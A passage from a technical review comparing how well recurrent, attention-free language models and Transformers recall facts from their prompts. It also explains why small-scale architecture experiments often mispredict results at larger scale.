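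The explanation is plausible but unproven. Allen-Zhu's larger models generally recall more than the smaller ones, but they also have larger states, so either slow learning or limited memory could explain the trend. The test scores don't show whether a model failed to store the year or stored it and failed to read it back. Allen-Zhu leaves open the possibility that training on about 10 trillion tokens, or on better data, would produce reliable recall within 4,000 tokens. A direct test would keep the state size fixed and train for much longer. If slow learning is the cause, recall should keep improving.

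The copying theorem is compatible with this explanation because it only sets an upper limit on how much text an attention-free model can copy. Any such model will eventually fail as the text grows. But by the figures above, a single layer could in principle hold tens of thousands of random tokens even at one bit per number, so failures at 500 tokens must have another cause.

### Gather-and-aggregate heads

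Difficulty reading from the state may be part of that cause. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found that retrieval in trained models depends on a few heads that work in two steps. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head collects the tokens of each choice into the last token of that choice's line. Then, at the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer picks out the summary that fits the question. The researchers found the same two steps in the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B and in two attention-free models: Falcon Mamba 7B and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama.

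In the study's best-known result, Bick and colleagues removed nearly half of a Llama model's layers and all but one attention head in each of the last two remaining layers. This model still scored 66.3% on MMLU, though its average on six tests of knowledge and common sense had fallen to 39.1%. Disabling either of the two heads lowered its MMLU score to about 25%, the level of guessing, but hardly changed its average on the other six tests.

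A complete model has other heads that can take over when some are disabled. The next table shows the effect of disabling the heads that mattered most for retrieval in three complete models. In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with Mamba-2 and global attention layers, the researchers disabled only attention heads.

| Model | MMLU, all heads | 10 disabled | 20 disabled | 30 disabled | Six other tests, all heads | Six other tests, 30 disabled |
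|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Transformer) | 68.1 | 61.9 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Llamba-8B (attention-free) | 60.7 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 68.2 |
| Zamba2-7B (global attention) | 65.1 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 70.6 | 67.3 |

Removing 20 attention heads from Llama lowers its MMLU score by 30 points, but lowers its scores on the other tests by less than 4. This supports the view that MMLU depends heavily on using the list of choices in the prompt. It also fits the finding that NVIDIA's Mamba-2 did much better when the prompt left out the choices.

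Llamba loses less than 3 points even with 30 heads disabled, which Bick and colleagues take as a sign that no single head handles recall well. In cut-down models, Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

Recurrent models have less precise heads than Transformers. Their gather heads take in tokens from outside the answer choice they are summarising, and their aggregate heads pick up the tokens next to each summary as well as the summary itself. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the way a recurrent state blends neighbouring tokens.

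Judging from the formulas, recall may also be hard because linear recurrence lacks the exponential that attention applies to its scores. Suppose a query matches the right summary with a score of 8 and each of the other three with a score of 4. The exponential gives the right summary about 95% of the weight, compared with 40% (8/20) without it. A recurrent layer can improve on this by learning keys that overlap less, but it has no built-in operation that turns a moderate difference in scores into a nearly complete choice. Decay doesn't help either, because it affects neighbouring tokens almost equally.

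To test whether aggregation was the weak point, Bick and colleagues trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. The assembled model averaged 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but scored only 33% on MMLU. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most made little difference to the MMLU score or lowered it, but one layer with two strong aggregate heads raised it to 50%. Restoring just one head from that layer raised it to 44%.

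These results don't rule out aggregation in recurrent layers. The finished Llamba-8B scored 60.7 on MMLU, much closer to Llama's score than the model whose layers the researchers had trained separately. With enough training, many weak heads can apparently perform nearly as well as a few sharp ones, at least for a list of four choices. Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2025) instead found that Transformers and state-space models retrieve information in different ways. Bick and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because of the models used, since Arora's study used artificial tasks and networks with at most three layers.

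Retrieval demands less of the recurrent layers in a hybrid model. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every global attention layer, one attention layer looked up the answer, but the recurrent layers just before it determined which key it looked for. When they took the output of those recurrent layers at the end of one prompt and inserted it at the end of another prompt with the same dictionary, the model answered the first prompt's question 99% of the time.

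In a hybrid model, the attention layer's KV cache stores the dictionary, so the recurrent layers don't need to predict which entry will be needed. Their state only has to carry the question. In smaller hybrids, the attention layers depended on the recurrent layers to do this. Disabling the recurrent layers just before the lookup cut accuracy from at least 99% to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and to zero in a 1-billion-parameter hybrid from IBM's Granite family.

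## Recall from the prompt, measured in trained models

Attention-free models with 7 to 8 billion parameters make mistakes on simple lookups in prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, where Transformers of similar size make almost none. Larger models and longer training have reduced these errors but not eliminated them. Griffin avoids them as long as the fact lies within its local attention window. Error rates depend heavily on the test, because finding one conspicuous sentence in a long text is much easier than finding one fact among several similar ones.

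### Looking up a phone number

Jelassi and colleagues introduced a phone-book task that other researchers have since given to larger models. The model reads a list of made-up names and numbers, two solved examples, and a question about another person on the list. A very short prompt might look like this:

> Nora Webb: 415-2087. Omar Lindt: 662-9310. Ida Castell: 538-1746. Leo Brandt: 907-4425. What is the phone number for Leo Brandt? 907-4425. What is the phone number for Ida Castell? 538-1746. What is the phone number for Nora Webb?

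The correct continuation is 415-2087. The pairs are random, so the model can't know them from training, and the question comes last.

De and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Hawk and Griffin and their 6-billion-parameter Transformer on this task. Hawk did reasonably well on very short phone books but failed as they got longer. The Transformer was almost perfect up to the length of its training sequences and failed beyond it. Griffin was perfect as long as the phone book fitted into its 1,024-token attention window. Its accuracy began to fall beyond that, but it still did better than the Transformer on very long phone books.

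Griffin's accuracy would fall only gradually even if it remembered nothing from outside the window, because the question can be about any entry. In a phone book of 2,048 tokens, about half of the answers would still be inside the window. The perfect scores are therefore evidence for local attention, but little evidence about Griffin's recurrent layers.

Hawk's architecture can learn to retrieve tokens from the prompt when it is trained to do so. De and colleagues trained tiny versions of Hawk, Griffin and a Transformer, with about 250,000 parameters each, to copy 16 tokens scattered among roughly a thousand meaningless ones. All three learned to do this perfectly, but Hawk learned much more slowly than the Transformer. Griffin kept up with the Transformer even though it had only one local attention layer. In a second task, the models had to recall only the single token that followed a special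 marker, so a fixed-size memory was no handicap. Unlike the Transformer, Hawk and Griffin could still do this on sequences far longer than those in training.

### NVIDIA's models on the same task

Waleffe and colleagues ran the phone-book task on their 8-billion-parameter models, using 20 random phone books at each length. After 1.1 trillion training tokens, the Transformer scored close to 100% up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens.

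The wrong answers often had several correct digits in the correct places. For Nora Webb, a model might answer 415-2746. Two random seven-digit numbers would agree in only 0.7 places on average, so the state must have held some information about the entry. Waleffe and colleagues call this "fuzzy memory". Such errors would occur if reading the state returned a blend of several entries.

Both Mamba models did better when the prompt named the person before the phone book, but their accuracy still fell before the phone book reached 4,096 tokens. A name and one number take fewer than 60 bits, so the remaining errors can't come from a lack of space. More likely, the models had not learned to use the name to decide what to store.

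Longer training improved exact recall only a little. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 still couldn't retrieve numbers accurately from phone books of more than about 1,000 tokens. The apparent improvement from 500 tokens to 1,000 is uncertain, because with 20 trials a single error changes the score by 5 points, and the longer run also used different data and a higher learning rate. The same change in training helped much more on MMLU, where it almost closed Mamba-2's gap.

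Four layers of global attention were enough to fix the recall problem in NVIDIA's hybrid. It looked up numbers without error in phone books of up to 5,500 tokens, somewhat beyond its training length. After further training on sequences of 128,000 tokens, it did the same in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

### Five birth years in unrelated text

A model might do badly on a phone book because such text is rare in its training data, so Allen-Zhu designed a test around a common kind of sentence. The prompt gives five people's birth years in the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", with passages from Wikipedia between them. It ends with the start of the first person's sentence, which the model has to complete. The question is never about the last person, because a model could answer correctly by repeating the most recent birth year without matching the name.

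The names are random, and the years are five different ones between 1950 and 2009. Each model answered 1,000 questions at each length, and an answer counted as correct if its first 10 tokens contained the right year. Choosing one of the five years at random would score 20%. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models after 1 trillion training tokens.

| Tokens of unrelated text | Attention-free models | Transformers |
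|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | 94.9–98.2% | at least 99.5% |
| 2,000 | at most 68.2% | above 97% |
| 4,000 | at most 50.2% | 94.6% with Canon layers |

The scores include some lucky guesses. If a model picks one of the five years at random whenever it no longer has the answer, a score of 68.2% would mean it retrieved the year about 60% of the time. On the same assumption, the best attention-free model would have retrieved it about 38% of the time at 4,000 tokens.

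The results at 2,000 tokens are the cleanest evidence, because those prompts are well within every model's training length. With 4,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, the full prompt can exceed the 4,096 tokens on which the Transformers and the largest recurrent models trained, so the test also measures performance at unfamiliar lengths. This greatly affects Transformers' scores. At 1.3 billion parameters, the plain Transformer scored 39.8% and the version with Canon layers 93.1%. With 5,000 tokens of text, the plain Transformers scored between 0 and 2.6%, and the best recurrent models beat them because recurrent models lose accuracy more gradually.

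Allen-Zhu also tried cities, colleges and full birth dates in place of years, and varied the wording of the question. The attention-free models' recall remained imperfect.

### Does scale close the gap?

With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the lowest score of any attention-free model rose from 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters to 94.9% at 8 billion. The trend at 2,000 tokens is less clear. The table shows the scores of the two strongest recurrent designs, both with Canon layers.

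| | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 48.3% | 71.4% | 66.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.9% | 54.9% | 68.2% |
| Length of training sequences | 16,384 | 12,288 | 4,096 |

Gated DeltaNet improves with each increase in size, but gated linear attention gets slightly worse between 3 and 8 billion parameters. No attention-free model scored above 73.3%, and the one that reached this score wasn't among the largest.

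The trend is less reliable because, as the last row of the table shows, the smaller recurrent models trained on sequences up to four times as long as those of the 8-billion-parameter models. This may have made them better at keeping information over long distances, so the largest models might have had a clearer lead with equal training lengths. The smaller models' scores are also the best of three learning rates instead of two.

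Random variation between training runs may also be large. Each score is based on 1,000 questions, so the choice of questions adds an error of only about 1.5 points. That is too small to explain why gated linear attention leads by 16.5 points at 3 billion parameters but trails by 1.6 at 8 billion. Repeated training runs would be needed to tell whether the 16.5-point lead came from the design or from chance.

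Even if the steadier trend continues, increasing model size alone is unlikely to fix recall quickly. As Gated DeltaNet grew about sixfold, from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, its error rate fell from 52.1% to 31.8%. If another sixfold increase cut errors by the same proportion, a model with about 50 billion parameters would still get 19% of the questions wrong. This is a very rough extrapolation from three models, and it assumes the amount of training text stays the same. Larger models normally train on more text, which could also improve recall.

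### Why single-needle tests look nearly perfect

The best-known test of recall, the magic-number test, hides a sentence, or "needle", in other text. The needle assigns a number to a word, and the prompt ends with a request for that number. All of Allen-Zhu's models were almost perfect on this test with 500 tokens of text. In the easiest version, which hides the needle in repeated filler sentences, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models with 8 billion parameters scored 100% even at 8,000 tokens, about twice their training length.

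A single needle stands out from the text around it, and there are no other needles to confuse it with. A model that remembers just one number can therefore answer correctly without checking which word the number belongs to. NVIDIA's results include tests where the model does have to check. Waleffe and colleagues tested their three models, each trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, on RULER, a suite of artificial long-text tasks, using prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

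| Task | Mamba-2 | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number in repeated filler | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One number in ordinary text | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| One long random identifier in ordinary text | 83.0 | 75.3 | 95.8 |
| Competing needles, first version | 40.3 | 99.5 | 89.5 |
| Competing needles, second version | 13.8 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| Competing needles, third version | 5.5 | 58.0 | 96.0 |
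| Several values for one key | 35.0 | 96.6 | 97.9 |
| Questions about several keys | 49.1 | 95.1 | 97.6 |

Mamba-2 nearly matches the Transformer at recalling a single number and beats it at recalling a single identifier. When the prompt contains competing needles, its score drops to 40% or less. The needles all look equally artificial, so their odd appearance no longer helps the model decide which one to report.

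Every model passed the birth-year test without the unrelated text, so competition between similar facts isn't enough to cause failure. The models seem to have difficulty when similar facts are combined with a long text.

Small recurrent models can fail to retrieve even one needle. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, including one that used Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer from Kimi Linear. On four single-needle tasks, that model gave the complete answer 37.2% of the time, averaged over prompts of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. On three of those tasks, with a slightly different prompt, it predicted 91.9% of the answer tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. One wrong token makes a long number wrong, so a test that requires the whole answer can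 make a model's memory look worse than it is.

### Reading comprehension

Artificial tests isolate recall, but people are more likely to ask a model about a document. Allen-Zhu used a suite of six tasks of this kind from *Just read twice* (JRT). Two require extracting facts from documents, and the other four require answering questions about a passage, such as who located the wreck of the Titanic. The prompts are no longer than 2,048 tokens, so they fit within every model's training length.

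| Parameters | Plain Transformer | Transformer with Canon layers | Best attention-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.6 | 57.8 | 54.5 |
| 3 billion | 58.1 | 59.8 | 56.7 |
| 8 billion | 64.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 |

The better Transformer leads at every size on these fairly ordinary reading tasks, and its lead shrinks only from 3.3 to 2.7 points as the models grow. This gap is far smaller than the 30-point gap in the birth-year test at 2,000 tokens.

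The gap is smaller partly because scores on these tasks depend on more than retrieval. The model also has to understand the question, and it may already know the answer from training. Lindqvist and Orvieto separated these effects by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a different one and checking whether the model gave the replacement. On trivia questions in their usual form, a Transformer gave the replacement 16.4% of the time and the Kimi Delta Attention model 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words just before the answer in the passage, the scores rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. Both models were bad at using the question to find the right place in the passage, which hid most of the difference in their ability to retrieve what was there.

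Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA tested larger models on nine long-document tasks, and Mamba-2 fell further behind the Transformer. It averaged 34.3, compared with 40.7 for the Transformer and 40.8 for the hybrid. Its largest deficit, 14 points, was on a task that requires classifying questions by following examples in the prompt. The documents were usually longer than the models' training sequences, so these scores also reflect how each model handles lengths it wasn't trained on.

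### Changing the memory update or the training

The delta rule gave no consistent gain in the birth-year test, although it should help with recall. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, Gated DeltaNet roughly tied with gated linear attention at the smallest and largest sizes and did much worse at 3 billion parameters.

The delta rule also doesn't seem to make a state of a given size hold much more. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers with equal state sizes on artificial recall tasks. When copying 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention got 91.4% right and DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without decay, got 90.4%. DeltaNet was better at retrieving values from 4,096 key-value pairs, at 84.0% compared with 73.7%. A single layer of either kind could recall thousands of items, far more than the five birth years that 32-layer models failed to keep.

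If trained models recall so much less than their layers can hold, training is an obvious thing to change. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a DeltaNet language model a passage of 4,096 tokens followed by the same passage again. The model predicted about 50% of the repeated tokens correctly, hardly better than without the first copy. After further training on copying, it predicted 99.8% correctly with a state of the same size, but its accuracy on text it had not just seen fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

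A milder method kept most of the model's ordinary ability. During the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave more weight to tokens that the model could predict much better with a long context. Across four recurrent designs, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 points on extracting facts from documents and 5.2 points on answering questions. The models became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity on two standard collections rising by an average of 2.0.

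Using both changes throughout training brought the Kimi Delta Attention model to 48.9% on document extraction, close to the 52.1% of a normally trained Transformer. Recall improved greatly while the state stayed the same size, which supports the slow-learning explanation. The result doesn't show that the two architectures are now equal, because the same changes also improve Transformers. Nobody has reported whether the method works as well at 8 billion parameters, where a small loss on ordinary text might matter more than it does in an experiment.

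### Reading twice, or storing more than the state

Reading the prompt twice requires no new training, but it doubles the processing, and the system has to keep the original text until the second reading. The JRT scores already include this remedy, because each of the six tasks has a one-reading and a two-reading version, and the attention-free models still trail on the combined average. NVIDIA's phone-book results also suggest that reading twice is only a partial solution, because the Mamba models made mistakes even when they were given the name in advance.

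Other methods add a second memory. *Memory Caching* saves copies of the recurrent state as the model reads, so that later tokens can draw on earlier versions. The memory grows with the text, and the method takes more computation than a recurrent model but less than a Transformer. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) instead adds a small cache of exact entries. With 340 million parameters, its model had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than a Transformer (22.9 versus 26.9) and was much better than Gated DeltaNet at needle-in-a-haystack retrieval in up to 32,000 tokens. Looking up exact entries in a cache is close to what attention does, so the model is arguably a hybrid.

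*History Replays Itself* (Schmidhuber, October 2026) introduced NoteBank, which stores selected pieces of the original text. It chooses them as the model reads, before any question arrives, and labels them using the model's internal features. When a question arrives, NoteBank finds the relevant pieces and runs them through the model again. At one million tokens, this raised Gated DeltaNet's average on six RULER retrieval tasks from 1.7% to 70.3% without additional training.

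The method adds at most 0.025% to the computation, and its stored data take up about 1/2,600 of the space of a Transformer's full KV cache. For a layer like the one in Olmo 3, with full multi-head attention, that would be about 6 MiB at a million tokens instead of 15,600 MiB. The 6 MiB is still roughly six times the size of a Gated DeltaNet layer's recurrent state.

The gain from 1.7% to 70.3% looks especially large because a million tokens is far beyond the lengths at which these recurrent models work well unaided. Nearly a third of the answers are still wrong. Schmidhuber found no significant drop in retrieval between 4,000 and one million tokens, so text length probably isn't the main cause of the remaining errors. NoteBank may fail to store a detail that later matters, since it has to select what to store before the question appears, or it may retrieve the wrong piece.

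## Why small experiments predict large ones poorly

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs about $100,000, so researchers usually test new recurrent designs on models with about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Experiments of that size have missed differences that were clear in larger ones. Recall problems are easier to detect. Attention-free models of this size were already worse than Transformers at finding a birth year in 500 tokens of unrelated text. A small study can therefore be informative when it tests a specific skill that the models have begun to learn, but its average scores are a poor guide to how two designs will compare at scale.

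### Random variation between runs

Two runs of the same model get different scores if they start from different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training text. Allen-Zhu measured this variation in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The seed alone changed scores by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ and 1 to 3 on other standard benchmarks. Scores varied more on tests where the model has to write an answer, by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which both test extracting facts from documents. The variation was similar when only the starting weights changed.

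Suppose one architecture is truly better by 1 point, and each run's score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the worse architecture scores higher 24% of the time. With five runs of each, the worse one has the higher average about 6% of the time.

Small experiments can miss a real gain. Canon layers, which mix each token with the three before it, gave Transformers no clear gain in the small experiments. When Allen-Zhu trained on at least ten times as many tokens, at every size the worst Transformer with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the best one without them. The longer runs also used a better dataset, so either the extra training or the data could have made the gain visible.

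Some benchmarks are more reliable than others at small scale. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on 25 datasets. They compared pairs of datasets, checking how often the one that gave the better small model (60 to 750 million parameters) also gave the better model at 1 billion. For each benchmark, they also divided the spread of scores across models by the noise, meaning the variation in one model's score near the end of training. For example, if the models score between 36 and 44 and average 40, the spread is 8/40 = 0.2. If one model's last few checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the noise is 0.8/40 = 0.02, and the ratio is 10.

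This ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often the small models gave the right ranking, while neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted much. The study is only indirect evidence about recurrent models, because it compared datasets instead of architectures and its target model was also small. Even with a steady benchmark, tests on small models can't reveal a weakness that appears only in larger ones.

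### Tests on which every model is guessing

A model that knows the answer to a fraction $p$ of the questions and guesses the rest will score

$$\text{score} = g + (1-g)\,p$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing. On a test with four choices, a model that knows 2% of the answers scores 26.5%, and one that knows 1% scores 25.75%. The first model knows twice as much, but the gap of 0.75 points is about as large as the typical difference between two runs of the same model on MMLU. This is why Hawk's near-ties with the Transformer on MMLU at 1 and 3 billion parameters gave no warning of its deficit at 7 billion.

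More and better training data, as well as more parameters, can lift a model above the guessing level on MMLU. Allen-Zhu's plain 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer scored 44.5 after training on a trillion tokens of high-quality text, while early 7-billion-parameter versions of xLSTM, trained on 160 billion tokens, scored between 29.2 and 37.8. A small model trained on enough good data can therefore give a more useful comparison on MMLU than a larger model trained on too little.

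For some skills, even 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens are not enough. In Allen-Zhu's two-hop test, the model has to combine two statements to find a birth year:

> Mara Quill was born in the year of 1962. Theo Lanning was born in the same year as Mara Quill. Theo Lanning was born in the year of

The full prompt contains three birth years, so guessing scores 33.3%. In the small experiments, all the models scored between 30% and 36%. Even at 8 billion parameters, only the Transformers scored clearly above guessing, at about 50%. By the formula above, a score of 50% corresponds to guessing on three quarters of the questions.

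The prompt is only about 100 tokens long, and every model could almost always look up a directly stated year when there was no unrelated text, so the difficulty is in combining the statements. Allen-Zhu also tried different wordings, prompts with three solved examples, and several hybrid models, but none of these changes produced reliable answers. A three-hop version would presumably need even larger models.

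A test can also be too easy to show the recall gap. On the single-needle tests with 500 tokens of text, all 24 of Allen-Zhu's main model configurations scored at least 99.4%.

### Lower loss with worse recall

Validation loss varies less between runs than most benchmark scores, but it averages over every token in a text. Suppose 5% of tokens depend on recall from the prompt, and a new model's loss is 0.4 higher than a Transformer's on those tokens and 0.03 lower on the rest. The new model's overall loss would be about 0.009 lower, even though it is worse at recall.

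| Tokens | Share of text | Difference in loss | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on recall | 5% | +0.40 | +0.0200 |
| All others | 95% | −0.03 | −0.0285 |
| Total | 100% | | −0.0085 |

The new model has the lower average loss, but it gives a recalled name a probability of only about 40%, compared with the Transformer's 60%. Its advantage on an ordinary token is tiny, such as 31% compared with 30%.

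Allen-Zhu's largest models show a similar pattern. All six attention-free versions with 8 billion parameters have lower perplexity on WikiText than the plain Transformer but are less reliable at finding a birth year in 500 tokens of unrelated text. With Canon layers, the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet have almost the same perplexity but differ greatly in recall.

Averages over benchmarks can be just as misleading. At one learning rate, Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers averaged 67.9 on 13 standard tests, and the Transformer with Canon layers averaged 67.1. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the same Gated DeltaNet model found the right birth year 68.2% of the time, and the same Transformer found it 98.2% of the time.

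Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, found that models with the same loss can perform very differently after further training on language-understanding tasks. They compared ten architectures, most of them variants of the Transformer, in models with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. Three of the models reached a loss of 1.61 and were then trained further and tested on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A standard Transformer with 738 million parameters scored 78.3. A Funnel Transformer with 2.9 billion, which shortens the sequence as it reads, scored 68.0, and an MLP-Mixer with 2.9 billion, which reads the input without attention, scored 58.9.

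These architectures differ from current recurrent models, so the gaps may not be the same size in current models. But the result shows that a model can match a Transformer's loss and still be much worse at using the information in its input.

### Learning rates and training conditions

A poorly chosen learning rate can make an architecture look incapable of a task that it can learn. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) repeated the multi-query recall experiments of Arora and colleagues with more closely spaced learning rates. Transformers did well over a wide range, while Mamba scored close to zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow range that the original settings could miss. With the right rate, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than the width of the model.

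Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that Transformers and recurrent models differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can represent. Their experiments support part of this claim, since a better learning rate removed some apparent limits. But they used models with one or two layers on artificial tasks, and Hyena still trailed the Transformer at small widths. Tuning also can't remove the limit a fixed-size memory places on copying. Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate for every architecture and still found a large recall gap at 8 billion parameters.

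The number of layers also affected the ranking. With one layer, Mamba could solve the recall task while the Transformer did no better than guessing, but with two layers the Transformer solved it easily. Recurrent models gained most from extra width and Transformers from extra depth, so a comparison at a single width and depth can favor either one.

Poor tuning can exaggerate a gain as well as a weakness. Allen-Zhu cites a study of optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training. Developers had reported that new optimizers cut training by 29% to 50%. Compared with a well-tuned standard optimizer, one major group of them cut it by at most 9% in models with 1.2 billion parameters.

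Unequal training conditions can cause similar errors. For example, RWKV-4 was trained on shorter sequences than Pythia, which may have contributed to its deficits on tests that require reading a passage. Allen-Zhu's small recurrent models were trained on sequences up to four times as long as the Transformers', but they still recalled less from prompts of 2,000 tokens. The difference in training length therefore can't explain their deficit, and may have made it look smaller.

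### Access to neighbouring tokens

When a new recurrent model beats an old one, some of the improvement may come from a component unrelated to the new memory update. The original gated linear attention had no short convolution to mix neighbouring tokens, and its developers added one to their code later. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet had convolutions from the start. Comparing either model with the original gated linear attention therefore measures the combined effect of the convolution and the memory update.

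Some models depend heavily on the convolution. When Allen-Zhu removed it from Mamba-2 in the small experiments, the model's scores fell to about those of gated linear attention without a convolution. Removing it from Gated DeltaNet made little difference on these benchmarks. That model's memory update seems to provide some of the same access to nearby tokens.

In the larger runs, both models had a convolution. The table shows Gated DeltaNet's lead in points over gated linear attention, before and after Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to both.

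| Parameters | Average of 13 tests | Average with Canon | MMLU | MMLU with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | −0.3 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 8 billion | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Adding Canon layers to both models removes Gated DeltaNet's lead in average score, which would otherwise suggest that the delta rule helps at every size. Gated DeltaNet still leads by about a point on MMLU at the two larger sizes, but that is within the usual variation between checkpoints.

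The delta rule may still help with skills that these tests don't measure, and it does help models that lack Canon layers. But if a small study gives only the new model better access to neighbouring tokens, we can't tell whether the new memory update caused the gain. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the differences between recurrent models with convolutions were within the noise.

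### Rankings that change with size

Even a carefully matched small experiment can mislead if the architectures improve at different rates as they grow. Tay and colleagues tested this by training more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table shows three of their architectures: the standard Transformer, the Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, and the Performer, an early model with linear attention. Lower loss and higher SuperGLUE scores are better.

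| Size | Loss: Transformer | Loss: Evolved | Loss: Performer | SuperGLUE: Transformer | SuperGLUE: Evolved | SuperGLUE: Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.88 | 56.9 | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.44 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.23 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 53.4 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 2.16 | 78.3 | 77.1 | 52.4 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | – | 81.5 | 78.3 | – |

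The Evolved Transformer has a slightly lower loss than the Transformer at the smallest size and higher SuperGLUE scores at the two smallest, but it does worse on both measures from "base" upward. It has more parameters than the Transformer at the two smallest sizes and fewer at the largest, which may explain part of the reversal. But it also does worse at "large", where it has about a third more parameters.

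The Performer trails the Transformer at every size, but its SuperGLUE deficit grows from 8 points to 26, so a small experiment would have ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated the gap. This is weak evidence about today's recurrent models, because the Performer has no decay to clear old information from its memory, and later designs have kept pace with Transformers on loss much better. Tay and colleagues found more broadly that a result at one size may not hold at another.

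Allen-Zhu's scores on BabiLong may be an example from newer models. In this test, a model answers questions about short stories scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. A story might describe Charlie picking up a bottle and walking to the balcony, and the question might be where the bottle is. The table shows average scores over five tasks and four text lengths. The last column gives the attention-free models' training sequence length. The Transformers always trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

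| Parameters | Plain Transformer | Transformer with Canon | Best attention-free model | Average of six attention-free models | Attention-free training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 36.0 | 45.3 | 40.5 | 38.4 | 16,384 |
| 3 billion | 42.4 | 49.4 | 42.6 | 40.5 | 12,288 |
| 8 billion | 51.3 | 55.3 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 4,096 |

The plain Transformer trails the best attention-free model by 4.5 points at the smallest size, roughly ties it at 3 billion parameters, and leads by 6.5 points at 8 billion. Researchers who stopped at 1.3 billion parameters could have concluded that recurrent models are better at this task.

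However, the scores are noisy. Training the smallest plain Transformer on twice as many tokens lowered its score from 36.0 to 34.1, and adding Canon layers to gated linear attention at 8 billion parameters lowered its score by 2.6 points. Comparing the best of six attention-free models with a single Transformer design also favors the attention-free models. At the smallest size, the plain Transformer still trails the six models' average, but by only 2.4 points.

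A more serious problem is that training length changed along with model size. The smaller attention-free models trained on longer sequences than the Transformers, but the larger ones did not, so some of the reversal may be unrelated to size. The Transformer with Canon layers also leads at every size, by a margin that grows from 4.8 to 10.5 points. This suggests that the plain Transformer did poorly at 1.3 billion parameters because of a weakness specific to that version, perhaps in handling longer prompts, rather than because recurrence is generally better in small models.

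MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, similarly reported that weaknesses in a hybrid model became clear only at larger scale.

### Artificial tasks as a cheaper test

Small models can learn difficult skills if the training data teaches those skills directly. Allen-Zhu designed five artificial tasks to teach such skills and trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on each task separately. The tasks are to follow chains of links, trace several dependencies at once, store facts, do arithmetic without written steps, and produce text that obeys a nested grammar.

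In the chain task, the model might read the links C→A, D→C, A→B and B→D, then have to name the letter two steps after C, which is B (C→A→B). The training data includes both short and long chains, so the model can learn the easy cases first. Differences between architectures on such tasks can be as large as 90% versus 5%. Allen-Zhu repeated each comparison at several model sizes and levels of difficulty, so a result is less likely to depend on one lucky run.

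With Canon layers in every model, Transformers learned to follow chains two to four times as long as the attention-free models could. One version of the task needs less than 1,700 bits of memory, while the Mamba-2 model's state held about 1.2 million numbers. This supports the view that recurrent models have trouble learning to use their memory. A low score on these tasks means a model learned too slowly for the training budget, not that it could never learn the skill.

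Allen-Zhu later compared these results with the larger models trained on ordinary text:

| Result on artificial tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | No clear gain | Held in every matched comparison |
| Canon layers help gated linear attention most and Mamba-2 least | Not visible | Held in almost every case |
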